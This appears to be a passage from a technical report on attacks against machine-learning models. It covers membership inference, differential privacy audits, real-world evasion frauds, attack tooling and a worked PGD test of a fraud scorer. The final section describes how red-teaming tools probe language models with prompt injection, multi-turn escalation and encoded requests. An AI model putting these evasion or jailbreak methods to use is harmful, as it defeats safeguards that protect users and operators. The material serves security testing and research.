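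Predictions can reveal whether a record was in the training data because training lowers the loss on the training examples in particular. One training step on the fraudulent payment (2, 0.5, 1) raised its fraud probability from 0.88 to 0.89. The fraud scorer has only four adjustable numbers, so thousands of other payments would outweigh the effect of this one. A large neural network has enough weights to fit individual records, especially unusual ones, and its predictions tend to be more confident for those records than for similar ones that weren't in the training data.

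### From a loss threshold to LiRA

The simplest attack flags a record as a member if its loss is below a threshold τ:

member if L(x, y) < τ

Samuel Yeom and colleagues described this attack in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017). Its weakness is that an easy record has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) tested the attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier, using equal numbers of members and non-members. The attack was correct for 60% of the images. But for the 1% of images with the lowest losses, which it treats as the most likely members, it was correct only 48% of the time.

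Reza Shokri and colleagues had already proposed a more elaborate method in *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016). The attacker trains shadow models, which are surrogates built on data similar to the target's. Since the attacker knows which records each shadow model trained on, they can label its answers "in" or "out", train a classifier to tell the two apart, and apply it to the target's answers. The method still doesn't account for how hard each record is to classify.

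Carlini and colleagues' Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) does make that allowance. For each record, the attacker trains many shadow models, half with the record and half without it. The attacker takes the probability each model gives the record's true class and converts it to log-odds, as the fraudster did to copy the scorer. These scores roughly follow a bell curve, so the attacker fits an "in" curve to the scores from models trained with the record and an "out" curve to the rest. The likelihood ratio Λ is the height of the "in" curve at the target model's score, divided by the height of the "out" curve there.

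Suppose the scores for one record have a mean of 4 if it was in training and 1 if it wasn't, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The target gives the record a score of 3.5, which is a probability of 0.97 for the true class. That is 0.5 below one mean and 2.5 above the other, so

Λ = e^(−0.5²/2) / e^(−2.5²/2) = e³ ≈ 20

The score is about 20 times more likely for a member than for a non-member, but the attacker must also account for how likely membership was beforehand. If only 1% of the people under suspicion were members, the score raises the probability that this person was a member to about 17%.

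### How well do the attacks work?

Carlini and colleagues argue that average accuracy is the wrong way to measure an attack. They imagine one attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about the rest, and another that is right about each person 50.05% of the time. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first exposes anyone.

They therefore report the true-positive rate (the share of members the attack identifies) at a very low false-positive rate (the share of non-members it wrongly flags). In the worked case, an attacker who accepts a false-positive rate of 0.1% can flag only scores above 4.09. This threshold would catch the record in 46% of the models trained on it, but the score of 3.5 would fall below it. The table gives their results at the same false-positive rate.

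| Data | Loss threshold | LiRA |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.0% | 8.4% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| Texas hospital records | 0.1% | 33.2% |
| Purchase histories | 0.0% | 4.1% |

Carlini and colleagues consider the hospital and purchase data too simple to support general conclusions. The purchase histories are the closest to financial data, but they are only a rough guide to how much a credit or fraud model would leak.

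LiRA does much worse against carefully trained models. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, repeated the attack with 256 shadow models. With stronger measures against overfitting, its true-positive rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 10.3% to 2.7%. Also starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet lowered the rate to 0.5% and raised accuracy on new images from 93.6% to 97.0%. On purchase histories, the rate fell from 4.5% to 0.8%, but accuracy also fell by 1.7 percentage points.

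Jebreel and Sánchez also set the threshold using shadow models, because an attacker wouldn't have the target's own training data, which earlier tests had used. They aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.001%. For models trained with the measures against overfitting, if 1% of candidates were members, then on average only 66.5% of the CIFAR-10 images that LiRA flagged would be members.

The usual test can also exaggerate the danger because testers often train each shadow model on a random half of one data set. The halves overlap, so the models vary less than they would if each were trained on fresh data. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can halve the measured variance. If the overlap had halved the variance in the worked example, the true variance would be 2, and a score of 3.5 would be only 4.5 times as likely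 for a member as for a non-member.

### Who is most exposed?

An attack's low average success rate can hide people at high risk. Jälkö and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which the true-positive rate averaged 4% but reached 99.9% for one record. Knolle and colleagues looked for such records in seven medical data sets, training 200 models on each set. They measured how often a model trained on a record gave it a higher score than a model trained without it. This figure, the AUC, is 0.5 for a useless attack and would be 0.98 in the worked case.

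Every data set contained a small group of highly vulnerable patients, even though the attacks did little better than guessing on average. In one data set, a table of 418,007 emergency-department visits, some patients remained vulnerable even when the attacker knew only basic facts such as their age, sex, complaints and vital signs. Patients from small groups tended to be at higher risk. Patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, for example, were more than twice as common among the most exposed 1% of records as in the whole table.

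Larger models exposed more people. On a set of skin images, no patient had an AUC of 0.95 or more with the smallest network, but one in ten did with a large one. The large network had been pre-trained on more than 14 million ordinary photographs, so the protection that Jebreel and Sánchez found from pre-training may not extend to the most exposed people. But in *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, Preen and Smith (2025) found no correlation between accuracy and leakage in tree models. Some training settings were consistently riskier across data sets, so developers can rule those out in advance.

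Removing names from the data offers little protection, because the attacker already has the record. *De-identification is not enough* reports an AUC of 0.79 for an attack on a model that assigned diagnosis codes and was trained on clinical notes with identifying details removed. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) found that training on a patient's data also shifted predictions on that patient's future records, including some made after the patient's health had changed, which could lead to a wrong diagnosis.

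Newer attacks need much less computation. The Robust Membership Inference Attack (RMIA), from 2024, compares a record with many similar ones and needs only one or two shadow models. Knolle and colleagues used it against two public chest X-ray models, with a third public model as the reference, so they did not have to train any models. The AUCs were 0.61 and 0.65, but these may partly reflect differences between hospitals, because the members and non-members came from different ones. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) describes a 2025 method that trains shadow models to imitate the target and reportedly beats LiRA on image benchmarks. According to Jebreel and Sánchez, RMIA does not outperform LiRA when the attacker can train more than 128 shadow models.

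Tabular foundation models are especially exposed because they read the labelled rows when they make a prediction. In *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model*, Alrawajfeh, Diaconu and colleagues (2026) attacked recent versions of TabPFN and TabICL that used a table of maternal-health records. For the most exposed record, the attack was right nearly 100% of the time. *TabPATE* (2026) found leakage even when a model returned only labels, without probabilities.

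### Inversion, attributes and properties

Other privacy attacks try to recover information the attacker doesn't already have. In model inversion, the attacker picks a class t and searches for the input that the model most confidently assigns to it:

maximise over x: p(t | x)

In 2015 Matt Fredrikson and colleagues used this method to reconstruct recognisable faces from face-recognition models. Carlini and colleagues note that inversion recovers aggregate details of a class, not individual training examples. In face recognition, this still invades privacy because each class is one person. On the fraud scorer, the search would produce an enormous payment from a brand-new account with many new payees, which describes fraud in general rather than any particular customer.

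In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a record and infers the rest. Suppose someone learns that the bank gave a fraud probability of 0.88 to a payment of twice the usual size from a six-month-old account. The scorer would give 0.73 with no new payees, 0.88 with one and 0.95 with two, so the customer must have added one new payee. In 2014, Fredrikson's group similarly used a model that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin to infer patients' genetic markers.

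Attribute inference can work on a bank's customer whether or not the model trained on their payments, because some of what it reveals comes from general patterns that hold for the whole population. To show that the training data leaked, a tester has to compare the attack's success on people in the training data with its success on similar people who weren't in it.

Property inference attacks try to learn a fact about the training data as a whole. Carlini and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Karan Ganju and colleagues, in which an attacker could infer from a classifier trained on bitcoin logs whether the machines that produced the logs had patches for Meltdown and Spectre, two processor flaws. Some of these attacks require more than predictions. *Privacy-Aware Early Detection of COVID-19 Through Adversarial Training* considers an attacker who can see the model's parameters during training,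 which is a risk in federated learning.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. A training method M satisfies it if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller privacy parameter ε gives a stronger privacy guarantee. The term δ is a tiny allowance, often one divided by the number of records, and leaving it out simplifies the arithmetic.

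Let D contain the record, let D′ lack it, and let S be all the models that would lead an attacker to flag it. The inequality then becomes a limit on membership inference:

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate

A matching limit applies to the cases the attacker doesn't flag, and it is the tighter of the two when ε is large. The table shows the tighter limit at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

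| ε | e^ε | Highest possible true-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 5.5% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

Differential privacy with ε = 1 guarantees that no attack, including those not yet invented, can do much better than guessing, but at ε = 8 the guarantee places almost no limit on how well an attack can do.

Developers usually achieve differential privacy by changing the training steps. They clip each example's gradient, which means limiting its length, and add random noise to the sum of the clipped gradients. The payment (2, 0.5, 1) has a gradient of length 0.30 when its label is fraud and 2.20 when its label is honest. Clipping at 1 leaves the shorter gradient unchanged but cuts the longer one by more than half. An unusual record therefore can't move the weights far, and the noise hides its remaining influence.

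Clipping and noise can both reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a small network that Carlini and colleagues trained with light clipping and no noise reached 84.0% accuracy. Adding substantial noise lowered this to 36.9%, while much tighter clipping with the same noise gave 61.3%. In their tests, a very small amount of noise reduced LiRA's success to chance, even though ε was far too large to guarantee any meaningful privacy. Knolle and colleagues conclude that patients need stronger protection than such results suggested. They measured risk for each person, whereas the earlier test measured success over all the images together, which could have hidden a high risk to a few people.

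The guarantee also weakens when one person contributes several records. If ε is 1 for each record, it can reach 5 for a patient with five records, which raises the limit on the true-positive rate from 0.27% to about 15%. With ε = 1 per record, Knolle and colleagues found patients whose risk exceeded the record-level limit. Developers can prevent this by applying the guarantee to all of a patient's records together.

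To protect privacy in tabular data, Alrawajfeh and colleagues developed PrivTab, a foundation model that compresses the labelled rows into a noisy summary and makes all its predictions from that summary. Across 33 data sets, it was more accurate than privately trained logistic regression and neural networks when the privacy requirement was moderate or strong. The neural networks matched its accuracy when the requirement was weak. PrivTab took about 10 milliseconds to fit a data set, while the others took minutes.

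Differential privacy still protects the people in the training data after someone copies the model, although it does not prevent the copying. Any calculation that uses only a differentially private model's outputs keeps the same guarantee, so a copy built from those outputs reveals no more about any one record than the guarantee allows.

### Checking the guarantee with planted records

A mathematical guarantee can fail in practice if the software has a bug, adds too little noise or miscalculates ε. To check for this, an auditor can plant an unusual record, called a canary, in some training runs and leave it out of others, then try to tell the resulting models apart. Rearranging the limit on membership inference gives the smallest ε consistent with the result:

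ε ≥ ln(true-positive rate / false-positive rate)

If the canary behaved like the record in the worked case, the auditor would detect it 46% of the time at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. ε would then be at least ln(464), or about 6.1, so a developer who claimed an ε of 1 would be wrong. A failed attack would not prove the claim right, since a better attack might succeed.

Mislabelled examples make good canaries. Carlini and colleagues added images with random labels to CIFAR-10 and found them much easier to detect than ordinary images. The main obstacle is the number of training runs an audit needs. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an auditor would expect only one false alarm in 1,000 models trained without the canary, which is too few for a reliable estimate. One-run audits avoid this by planting many canaries in a single model's training data, but Jälkö and colleagues warn that the reliability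 of these audits is fundamentally limited. Real people's records may be more or less exposed than the canaries, so an auditor who wants to know the risk to a particular patient has to test that patient's own record.

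## Have predictive models been attacked outside the laboratory?

Criminals have attacked predictive models in everyday use, and a few have made millions of dollars doing so. The known cases involve simple methods, such as disguises, altered logos and mass submissions. Researchers have also successfully attacked commercial products, sometimes with the more technical methods described in earlier sections. These demonstrations show that a product had a weakness, but not that criminals would find it worth exploiting.

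### Attacks by real adversaries

The NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues describes attempts to poison Gmail's spam filter, in which attackers used mass submissions to sway what the filter learned. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a regularly updated public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes a similar case involving VirusTotal, a service where anyone can submit a file for antivirus engines to examine. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Somebody had submitted many samples within a short time, all with the same compile time and with code that was 74–98% similar. The researchers found that somebody had used a code-rewriting tool to turn one file into many variants. Some variants would not run but still counted as the same ransomware.

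A detector trained on such files could learn from harmless programs, but MITRE lists the attacker as unknown and does not report that any detector became less accurate. The case is good evidence that somebody flooded the service, but not that the poisoning worked.

Attackers have fooled the face checks that banks and government agencies use to confirm the identity of people who apply online. Typically, one model compares a selfie with the photo on an identity document, and a liveness check looks for signs that a real person is in front of the camera. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the US identity-verification company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in late 2020. That figure covers only the attempts the company noticed, so it does not show how many others succeeded.

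MITRE describes one man who did get past ID.me. He obtained fake driving licences that combined stolen personal details with photos of himself in wigs, then wore the matching wig in each selfie. Between October 2020 and December 2021, he filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California. The state approved dozens of them and paid him at least $3.4 million. In May 2023, a court sentenced him to six years and nine months in prison for this and another fraud.

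In a scheme that began in 2018, two people in Shanghai got past the face recognition that protected the local government's tax system. They used a camera hijack, which feeds the system prepared images in place of the live picture. They then sent invoices from a shell company through the tax system and collected $77 million.

By October 2024, criminals could buy a tool for this kind of fraud. Researchers at Cato Networks, a security company, found a product called ProKYC that creates a fake identity document and a matching deepfake selfie video. The sellers offered it for opening accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges and other financial services. MITRE lists ProKYC as an incident, but it describes what a buyer could do with the tool and gives no number of completed frauds.

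### Do masks, wigs and deepfakes count as evasion?

The definition of evasion doesn't require a gradient or a small change, so a disguise can qualify. But a face check combines several decisions, and a fraud may cause an error in only one. The table shows which decisions are wrong when each type of fraud succeeds. The first two rows assume that the attacker has the victim's genuine document.

| Method | Does the face match the document? | Is a live person present? | Is the document genuine? |
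|---|---|---|---|
| Mask that resembles the victim | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
| Photo or video of the victim held up to the camera | Correct | Wrong | Correct |
| Forged licence and matching wig | Correct | Correct | Wrong |
| Forged document and matching deepfake | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |

Each of these cases counts as evasion if a predictive model made the wrong decision. The wig fraud did not evade the face matcher, which correctly matched two photos of the same man. The error was accepting the forged licence. Adversarial training would have made the matcher harder to fool, but it would not have stopped this fraud.

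Camera hijacking also involves an ordinary security failure, since the attacker replaces the picture before any model receives it. If the app could confirm that images came from the phone's own camera, it would block the attack without any change to the models.

Vassilev and colleagues count the ID.me attempts as real-world evasion, which fits the definition. These cases show that criminals will make some effort to fool a face check, but they aren't evidence that anyone outside research uses the optimised attacks that most of the literature is about.

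### Demonstrations on live products

In 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight found that adding a single string of data to the end of malicious files got them past Cylance's malware detector. An attacker could have reused the string instead of computing a new one for each file.

In the same year, researchers at Silent Break Security combined extraction with transfer. They built a copy of Proofpoint's email filter, studied the copy to learn what raised or lowered a message's score, and used what they learned to write malicious emails that the live filter let through. The US National Vulnerability Database lists the weakness as CVE-2019-20634, alongside ordinary software flaws.

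Companies have also attacked their own products. In 2021, a Kaspersky team tested one of the company's malware detectors by taking the role of gray-box attackers who knew only its features. Most of the malicious files they altered escaped detection. Microsoft's security teams ran exercises that included evasion attacks on an internal cloud service and a new product for running AI outside central data centres. They attacked the new product with automatically altered images.

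Other demonstrations cover a wide range of products:

- MITRE's own testers used a physical attack to make a commercial face-identification service pick a wrong identity of their choice.
- Researchers at Microsoft found 54 Android apps with models that an attacker could backdoor, including apps for recognising banknotes, checking faces and financial services.
- Miao, Feng and colleagues (2023) studied evasion of the image classifier that Google Chrome uses against phishing.
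- In 2024, iProov, a company that sells face verification, used face-swapped images to get past face recognition and liveness checks on mobile devices.

The newest predictive case in the catalogue dates from March 2025, when researchers at the company Skyld recovered models that the Google Photos app for Android uses to edit and analyse photos. Some were unencrypted, and the researchers captured others after the app had decrypted them for use. This gave them white-box access without querying the models, so a limit on queries would not have stopped them.

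*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, a 2023 review, is sceptical about such demonstrations. It examines cases from ATLAS and other well-known attacks that their authors called practical. In some, a successful attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted. In others, academics beat a production system, but it was unclear who else would want to. The objection applies less to the Cylance and Proofpoint demonstrations, because malware authors and phishers would obviously benefit from getting past those products.

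### Counting the cases

The July 2026 edition of ATLAS contains 68 case studies. MITRE labels each one an incident or an exercise, but does not sort them by type of model. The table groups them by the system involved. A case is predictive if that system mainly classifies, scores or matches its inputs, and generative if it produces text, images or actions. Shared infrastructure means software, data sets and model repositories that developers use for both kinds of system.

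| Added to ATLAS | Predictive | Generative | Shared infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2022 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| 2023–2025 | 4 | 19 | 6 |
| January–July 2026 | 1 | 21 | 1 |
| All case studies | 17 | 43 | 8 |
| Of these, incidents | 6 | 9 | 3 |

A few cases could go in more than one column. The table counts an attack on translation services as generative because those services produce text, and the Google Photos case as predictive although some of the product's models edit images. Moving either case would not change the overall pattern.

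The incident label also covers some cases that were not attacks on a model. One of the six predictive incidents is a security lapse at Clearview AI, a face-recognition company. An outside researcher got into its private code repository, but nobody is known to have altered a prediction. The other five involved real adversaries: VirusTotal, the Shanghai tax fraud, the ID.me wigs, ProKYC and a set of phishing pages with altered logos. Some generative incidents were not attacks on a model either, including two in which malware used a language-model service to receive or generate commands.

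Predictive systems made up 12 of the 16 cases added to ATLAS by the end of 2022, but only one of the 23 added in 2026. This does not show that attackers lost interest in them, because the mix also depends on which cases were collected and when. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a project with banks, security companies and other firms that added more than 20 case studies. The paper lists wider coverage of language models and agents among the project's achievements. Cases can also be added well after the event. The Google Photos case entered the catalogue 15 months after the researchers' work. ATLAS is useful for learning what kinds of attack are possible, but it can't show how common they are.

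### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient calculations. Their paper, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, was written by academics and researchers from companies including Meta and Norton. It grew out of a discussion at a July 2022 research seminar on machine-learning security, where several attendees from industry said "Real attackers guess" to explain why many practitioners in a survey did not see adversarial attacks as a serious problem.

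They then obtained data from a company's working phishing-page detector, which used deep learning and sent pages to human experts when it was uncertain. Most of the uncertain pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers looked more closely at a small subset of the rest and published screenshots of 100 pages that they called evasive. The phishers had used old, simple tricks, such as cropped, masked and blurred logos. Robust Intelligence's *Do Attackers Use Algorithms to Evade ML?*, a 2023 talk by two of the researchers, describes 11 evasion tactics that phishers use.

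Sources differ on the number of uncertain pages. The NIST report gives 4,600, while slides by Apruzzese and colleagues give about 9,000 for July 2022 alone, possibly because the figures refer to different stages of the sorting. Dividing 100 by either total gives 1–2%, but this doesn't estimate the share of phishing pages that are adversarial, because the researchers examined only a subset closely.

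According to MITRE's account of the phishing case, the altered logos got past the model meant to detect imitations of well-known brands, but other parts of the detector still flagged the pages.

Apruzzese and colleagues make the same point with Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers, so an attack that beats only the neural network would not get through. The first layers are meant to stop attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries. Deep learning is used mostly in the last layer, which few events reach. The system does not respond immediately, so a spammer can't easily tell which layer blocked a message.

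The researchers also argue that attackers choose whatever method takes the least effort, and that academic papers measure effort badly. Most count queries and ignore the attacker's working time. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. An attacker with little time might well prefer the third-placed team's method.

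Apruzzese and colleagues classed 88 of the 1,549 papers that four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021 as adversarial machine learning. Of these 88, 78 considered only deep learning, and just three gave any cost in dollars. This imbalance makes the literature a poor guide to what attackers usually do, although, as the researchers acknowledge, it doesn't make the results wrong.

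Work on network intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in network traffic, has reached similar conclusions. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that evasion is especially impractical when the detector keeps changing. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that outsiders can't see a detector's gradients and that these detectors aren't designed to answer outsiders' queries. It repeats the claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients, but it relies on earlier work by Apruzzese's group for this, so there was still little new evidence for or against the claim in 2026.

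### What practitioners report

Surveys of practitioners are another source of evidence about attacks, though most of the published figures measure how prepared organisations are. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations in 2020, and 25 of them said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. In the talk *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, Anderson (2021) cited a survey with a similar result, in which almost 90% of companies and government bodies said they were not equipped to protect their models. By then, researchers had written more than 2,300 papers on the subject in six years.

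*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 practitioners and compared their use of AI with the assumptions behind the six most studied attacks. Each of the six threat models applied to some real systems. But researchers often gave the attacker information that outsiders seldom have, and they studied models in isolation, although companies run them as parts of larger systems.

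These surveys support the argument that academic threat models assume an unrealistically capable attacker. But they can't show that attacks are rare, because an organisation without the tools to protect a model probably also lacks the tools to notice an attack on it.

### What might the record be missing?

Suppose a share a of organisations has been attacked, a share d of those notices, and a share r of those is willing to say so. The share that reports an attack in a survey is then

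a · d · r

If one organisation in ten has been attacked, one in ten of those notices, and half of those that notice admit it, then 0.5% of organisations would report an attack. A survey of 271 would turn up one or two reports, even though about 27 had been attacked. These shares are invented, but nobody has good measurements to replace them. A successful evasion attack is also hard to recognise afterwards. A fraudulent payment that the bank's model allowed looks like any other missed fraud, and the bank has little reason to investigate whether the thief guessed the amount or calculated it.

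The phishing study has a related gap, because its sample of uncertain pages would have missed any attack that made the detector confidently wrong. Careless attackers are more likely to appear in this sample than skilled ones. The Norton logs behind MITRE's phishing case have the same limitation if analysts look mainly at pages that some part of the system flagged. At the end of their slides, Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

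A real attacker can also automate a search without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), which tests a commercial malware detector, considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file and keeps whichever works best. The study's gradient attack works in much the same way, but uses the gradient to find the bytes that matter most. Defenders who conclude that attackers only edit logos by hand could overlook automated attacks that don't need gradients.

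The economic argument also depends on prices, which can fall. Suppose a phisher spends £1 on each hand-altered page and one in ten gets past the detector, so each success costs £10. Building a surrogate and the software to attack it costs £2,000, but after that each page costs 10p and four in five get through, so each further success costs 12.5p. The automated method becomes cheaper after

2,000 / (10 − 0.125) ≈ 203 successful pages

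For a phisher who needs only 50 pages, editing by hand costs less than building software to do it. If somebody else builds the software and sells it for £100, it pays for itself after 11 pages. ProKYC, a tool already sold for face fraud, lets buyers produce deepfakes without knowing how to make them.

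## Which tools run these attacks, and what do they miss?

Testers can run most of the attacks in the literature with free software. One of the broadest collections is the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a Python library that IBM started and later donated to the Linux Foundation's AI project. IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* lists evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference (attacks on the privacy of the training data) as the threats the library covers. The table compares ART with seven other tools.

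| Tool | Attacks | Data and models |
|---|---|---|
| ART | Evasion, poisoning, extraction, inference | Images, tables and other data; neural networks, conventional models and tree ensembles |
| Foolbox | Evasion | Mainly images; neural networks |
| CleverHans | Evasion | Mainly images; neural networks |
| SecML | Evasion, poisoning | Images and numerical features; support vector machines, other conventional models and neural networks |
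| TextAttack | Evasion | Text; language classifiers |
| Counterfit | Evasion, poisoning | Images, tables, text and audio |
| Privacy Meter | Membership inference | Images, tables and text |
| Dioptra | Whichever attacks the user adds | Ready-made support for PyTorch and TensorFlow models |

Microsoft's Counterfit gives testers one interface to many attack methods. Its users still have to know which attacks suit which data and how to tune them, according to Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*. All three work for Dreadnode, which makes a competing product, but Dheekonda also helped develop Counterfit.

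IBM Research's *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0* describes this early version of ART as intended mainly for visual recognition. Version 1.0 extended the library to conventional models and tabular data, which IBM Research considered especially useful to companies. Version 1.7.0 added attacks for malware classifiers and tabular data, according to NewReleases' *ART 1.7.0*. One of these, LowProFool, searches for changes to a table that nobody would notice, although a fraudster usually cares more about what a change costs.

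In June 2026, ART's latest version was still 1.20.1, from July 2025. People were still using it; pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* counted about 27,700 downloads in the previous 30 days, including automated ones. The release before 1.20.1, described in NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*, added a robustness score that uses generative models and support for newer object detectors. It also dropped support for the older frameworks MXNet and TensorFlow 1, so an organisation with a TensorFlow 1 model would need an older version of ART to test it.

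Software for this kind of research goes out of date quickly. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tried to run the code of 211 published defences for *AutoAdvExBench* and succeeded with 46. Most failures came from outdated libraries or missing instructions.

Dioptra is a platform for organising tests. It stores the details of each experiment so that others can repeat it. *Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation* (Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues, 2021) explains that users can swap data sets, models, attacks and defences. Dioptra left its trial phase in July 2024, according to SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing*, and had reached version 1.1.0 by May 2026. NIST's *Dioptra* suggests the platform for developers, buyers and outside auditors. A bank could use ART to run the attacks and Dioptra to keep the records.

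### A test of the fraud scorer

This small example shows what a tester has to decide when using ART. Suppose the bank has five fraudulent payments that its scorer correctly blocks, all from customers whose usual payment is £100.

**Wrapping the model.** ART puts each model inside a wrapper, which gives every attack the same way to get predictions and, where available, gradients. The tester here wraps only the scorer, which keeps its gradient but leaves out the software that turns a bank record into three features. Including that software would be more realistic, but any step that rounds or looks up a value can remove the gradient. The tester also gives the valid range of each feature so that no attack produces a negative payment.

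**The tester states which changes the attack may make.** The fraudster can't immediately make an account older, so the tester fixes account age. NewReleases' *ART 1.5.0* records that ART has masks for restricting an attack to certain features, and the tester uses one here. The L∞ budget is 1.0, so the payment size can change by up to the usual payment amount and the number of new payees by up to one.

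The scorer has a gradient, so the tester chooses PGD. FGSM would work equally well on a linear model, but PGD will still be suitable if the bank later switches to a neural network. The tester allows 20 steps of 0.1, more than enough to reach the edge of the budget.

The tester attacks only payments that the scorer blocks, since a fraudulent payment that it allows has already evaded detection. ART returns the altered payments, and the tester scores them again.

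| Original payment | Score | Altered payment | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.5, 1) | 2.0 | (1, 0.5, 0) | −0.2 |
| (1.5, 1, 1) | 1.0 | (0.5, 1, 0) | −1.2 |
| (3, 2, 1) | 2.0 | (2, 2, 0) | −0.2 |
| (4, 0.5, 0) | 3.4 | (3, 0.5, 0) | 2.2 |
| (1.2, 0.5, 1) | 1.04 | (0.2, 0.5, 0) | −1.16 |

Four of the five altered payments get through, so robust accuracy on this set is 20%. The tester can learn more from the altered payments than from that figure. The last one is worth only £20, although the thief could have sent £116 from the same account without a new payee. PGD searches for the change that most increases the model's loss, which is rarely the one that earns a thief the most money. The bank stops the fourth payment only because the attack budget rules out a large enough change. The thief could get it through by cutting it from £400 to £116.

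### What the test leaves out

The result depends heavily on the budget, and budgets from image research have little meaning for payments. Carlini, Rando and colleagues give 0.3 as the standard budget for MNIST digits. On the fraud scorer, a budget of 0.3 lets the thief cut a payment by £30 and remove three-tenths of a payee, which is impossible in practice. None of the five payments gets past the scorer, so it appears perfectly robust.

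Scaling a feature can change how much an attack budget allows without anyone noticing. Many developers divide each feature by its standard deviation before training. If payment size is measured in hundreds of pounds and has a standard deviation of 2.5, a budget of 0.3 on the scaled feature allows a cut of £75 instead of £30. A tester who compares two models at a budget of 0.3 may therefore be allowing the attacker much larger changes against one of them.

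Poor settings can also make an attack fail. PGD can't move a feature farther than the number of steps times the step size. Starting from the original payment, 40 steps of 0.01 move each feature by at most

40 × 0.01 = 0.4

whatever budget the tester has stated. The table shows the share of the five payments that the bank still blocks.

| Budget | Enough steps to use the whole budget | 40 steps of 0.01 |
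|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 20% | 100% |
| 3.0 | 0% | 100% |

The attack behind the flat right-hand column must be faulty, because it never succeeds even with a budget of 3.0, which lets the thief reduce most of these payments to zero. ART can plot this kind of security curve by running PGD at increasing budgets, and it also checks for signs of gradient masking.

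Even the middle column is misleading at 0.5, because both payments that get through have half a new payee, which is impossible. With one whole payee they would score about 0.4, and the bank would block them. The mask held account age constant but didn't restrict payees to whole numbers. The tester needs an attack with such constraints built in, like the one in *TabularBench*, or has to write the step that enforces them.

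Other errors are harder to spot. *Auto-ART* describes how earlier tests overestimated the robustness of diffusion-based purification, a defence that uses a generative model to clean an image before classifying it. The tests calculated the gradient through the cleaning step incorrectly and sampled too little of its randomness. When other researchers corrected both errors, the apparent robustness collapsed. *Auto-ART* also cites a benchmark that found bugs in three established verifiers, so even tools that claim to prove robustness need testing.

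The software that accompanies *Auto-ART* screens for hidden gradients before it runs any compute-intensive attack. In its tests, 92% of the configurations it flagged had hidden gradients. This figure doesn't measure how many cases the screening missed, which matters more to someone about to trust a good result.

ART accepts tree models from XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, as IBM Research notes, but wrapping a tree ensemble doesn't give it a gradient, so the tester needs a decision-based attack or a surrogate. If the surrogate attack fails, the tester should check whether the altered inputs fooled the surrogate itself. If they did, the attack failed to transfer, and the tree model may still be easy to fool with another method.

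The bank's rules can stop an attack that fools the scorer, or let a thief avoid the scorer altogether. Suppose the bank telephones the customer about any payment to a payee added within the past three days. A thief who adds the payee the day before would still fool the scorer, and ART would count the attack as successful, but the call might stop the payment. If the bank also lets payments under £30 through without scoring them, the thief can send £29 at a time without fooling any model. A test of the scorer alone would never find this.

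### What garak and PyRIT send and score

Two well-known tools for testing language models, garak from NVIDIA and PyRIT from Microsoft, work differently. Garak sends prompts from a library of probes and uses detectors to examine the model's responses. Dheekonda and colleagues list prompt injection (hiding instructions in the model's input), bias and invented facts among the problems garak looks for. *Auto-ART* reports that garak covers about 100 attack types.

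PyRIT can carry out an attack over several turns, for example by starting with harmless requests and gradually making them more harmful. It can also disguise a request by encoding or translating it. It handles audio, images, video and files as well as text. Its scorers grade the reply as true or false, on a scale, or by category. A scorer may be another language model, a content filter or the tester's own code.

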